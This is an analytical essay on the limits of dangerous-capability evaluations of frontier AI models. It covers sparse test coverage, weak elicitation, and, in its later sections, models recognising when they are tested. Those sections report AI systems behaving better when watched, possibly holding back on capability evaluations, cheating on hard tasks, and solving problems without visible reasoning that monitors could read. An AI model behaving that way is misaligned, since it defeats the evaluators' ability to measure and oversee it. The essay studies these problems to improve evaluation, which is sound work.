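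The usual reply is that evaluators don't have to depend on benchmarks. In its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists the evidence it used:

- eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight
- benchmarks that include MirrorCode, in which an agent recreates a complex program without seeing its source code
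- information from the companies about how they use AI agents
- public evidence about what AI had done, and about what it apparently hadn't

This approach found differences that a saturated benchmark would not show. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. These findings are a reasonable basis for assessing current risk. It is less clear whether the same methods could distinguish a model just above a threshold from a similar one just below it.

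Eight tasks are very few for separating models. If one model has a 75% chance of completing each task and another has a 50% chance, and the tasks are independent, the weaker model will match or beat the stronger one about 21% of the time. Experts can learn much more from open-ended work than whether an agent passed, because they can read how it approached the problem, but the result then depends on their judgment. Agents also sometimes cheat on hard tasks, so evaluators have to check that an apparent success is real.

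Evaluators could check open-ended methods with the same kind of blinded study they would use for a benchmark, and see whether two teams of judges rank the models the same way. For surveys and expert assessments, they could record a percentage for each new model at release, seal it, and compare it a year later with what skilled users had got the model to do. This would at least expose experts who gave much the same answer for every model.

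### How gaps in testing hide a crossed threshold

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a simple mathematical model of the effect of having too few hard tests. It places every AI model on a single scale of danger, $y$, and each test at the level of danger it can detect. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects.

The function $r(y)$ describes how sensitive testing is at each level. Tests aimed above a model's true level, $y_t$, always come back negative. The evaluator can therefore notice that the model has crossed a threshold $y^*$ only through tests that lie between the threshold and the true level. The chance of noticing is

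$$1-\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(y)\,dy\right)$$

The integral adds up the sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level. If $r$ is 2 and the model is 0.5 units over the threshold, the integral is 1 and the chance of detection is $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%. At 1.5 units over, the chance is 95%. If no tests fall between the threshold and the model's level, the integral and the chance of detection are both 0, however many tests there are below the threshold.

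In their main examples, Bova and colleagues put the threshold at level 5 on a scale that runs to 10. The table shows the chance that, when models reach level 10, an evaluator still hasn't noticed that they crossed the threshold.

| Sensitivity above the threshold | Good tests ($r = 2$) | Weaker tests ($r = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| The same at every level | Under 0.01% | 8% |
| Falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |

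Even weaker tests do fairly well if they cover the whole range, because evaluators have many chances to notice a dangerous capability. But if the threshold lies in a poorly tested part of the scale, the chance of missing the crossing rises above 80%, however good the tests at lower levels are. METR's suite has a similar weakness for any threshold above 16 hours. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests close to current models' level and tests of more severe dangers, so that the levels models reach next don't go untested.

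Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical model leaves out false alarms. It assumes that no test detects a danger that isn't there, so a single detection proves that an AI model is over the threshold. The formula therefore describes sensitivity but not discrimination. With real tests, taking the highest level that any test detects is a version of the any-one rule, so a leaked answer or a badly written task in any new test could cause a safe AI model to be rated over the threshold.

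The formula also overestimates detection when poor tools make every test miss the same dangerous models. Its chance of detection approaches 100% as testing becomes denser, but additional tests would still miss those models.

### When the most capable models lose the most points

Besides bunching together at the high end, scores can be too low, because evaluators haven't drawn out a model's full ability or because the model acts differently when it recognises a test. This can make dangerous models harder to tell from safe ones if some models lose more than others. The table gives made-up scores for two dangerous and two safe models.

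| Model | Full ability | Every model loses 20 points | Abler models lose more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous 1 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Dangerous 2 | 80 | 60 | 55 |
| Safe 1 | 65 | 45 | 60 |
| Safe 2 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| AUC | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |

A developer with a threshold of 72 would sort the models correctly if they all performed at full ability. If every model lost 20 points, the developer would pass all four, but could correct this by lowering the threshold to 52. No threshold works in the last column, because the most capable model has tied for the lowest score. Two models swap order whenever the more capable model's extra loss is larger than the true gap between them, so models close to a threshold are the easiest to put in the wrong order.

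Weak elicitation could plausibly produce this pattern. A weak model will fail a long task whatever tools it has, while a strong model might fail only because it had bad tools or reached its token limit. METR tries to prevent this by adjusting its setup on a small, separate set of tasks and checking that each model had enough tokens to work with. It especially doubts that people can judge the upper limit of a model's abilities when they have spent little time with it, and evaluators usually have the least experience with the newest and most capable model. The remaining gap between measured and actual ability is unknown for current models. A good estimate for one model wouldn't be enough, because the ranking depends on how the gap differs between models.

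#### How often do models suspect a test?

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could also lower some scores more than others. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February says that AI systems are typically aware of being tested and behave better when they are, and that capable models may also hold back on other evaluations. AISI's sandbagging exercise showed that this would be hard to detect.

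AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

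Evaluators often learn about such suspicions by reading a model's written reasoning, but this method may become less dependable. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A model that can do this could presumably also recognise a test without mentioning it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that some of the changes came faster than they had anticipated.

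Awareness of being tested differs between models and over time. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Anyone comparing the two groups midway through that period could have confused a difference in awareness with a difference in behaviour.

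A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models during automated behaviour audits and counted how often awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) puts the share at 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are lower than AISI's 96% partly because AISI counted even a passing thought, while Anthropic counted only influence on a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

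As a hypothetical example, if the same shares applied to a capability test and awareness lowered a model's score by 20 points in each affected run, Mythos 5.2 would lose 8.6 points on average and Opus 5 would lose 6.4. That 2.2-point difference could reverse the order of two models only if they were closely matched. But against a model with no awareness, Mythos 5.2 would be at an 8.6-point disadvantage, almost as large as its predecessor's nine-point lead over Opus 4.6 on the Virology Capabilities Test. Awareness could also raise scores, if a model that suspects a test tries harder or looks for ways to cheat.

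Evaluators could measure the effect by giving each model two versions of the same tasks, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and comparing how much each model's score changes. The second version is hard to make convincing. METR is considering highly realistic simulations for its tests of behaviour but says it is unclear whether they are feasible. It is also exploring probes that check a model's internal activity for signs of reasoning about being tested, which would help if that reasoning stops appearing in the model's written output.
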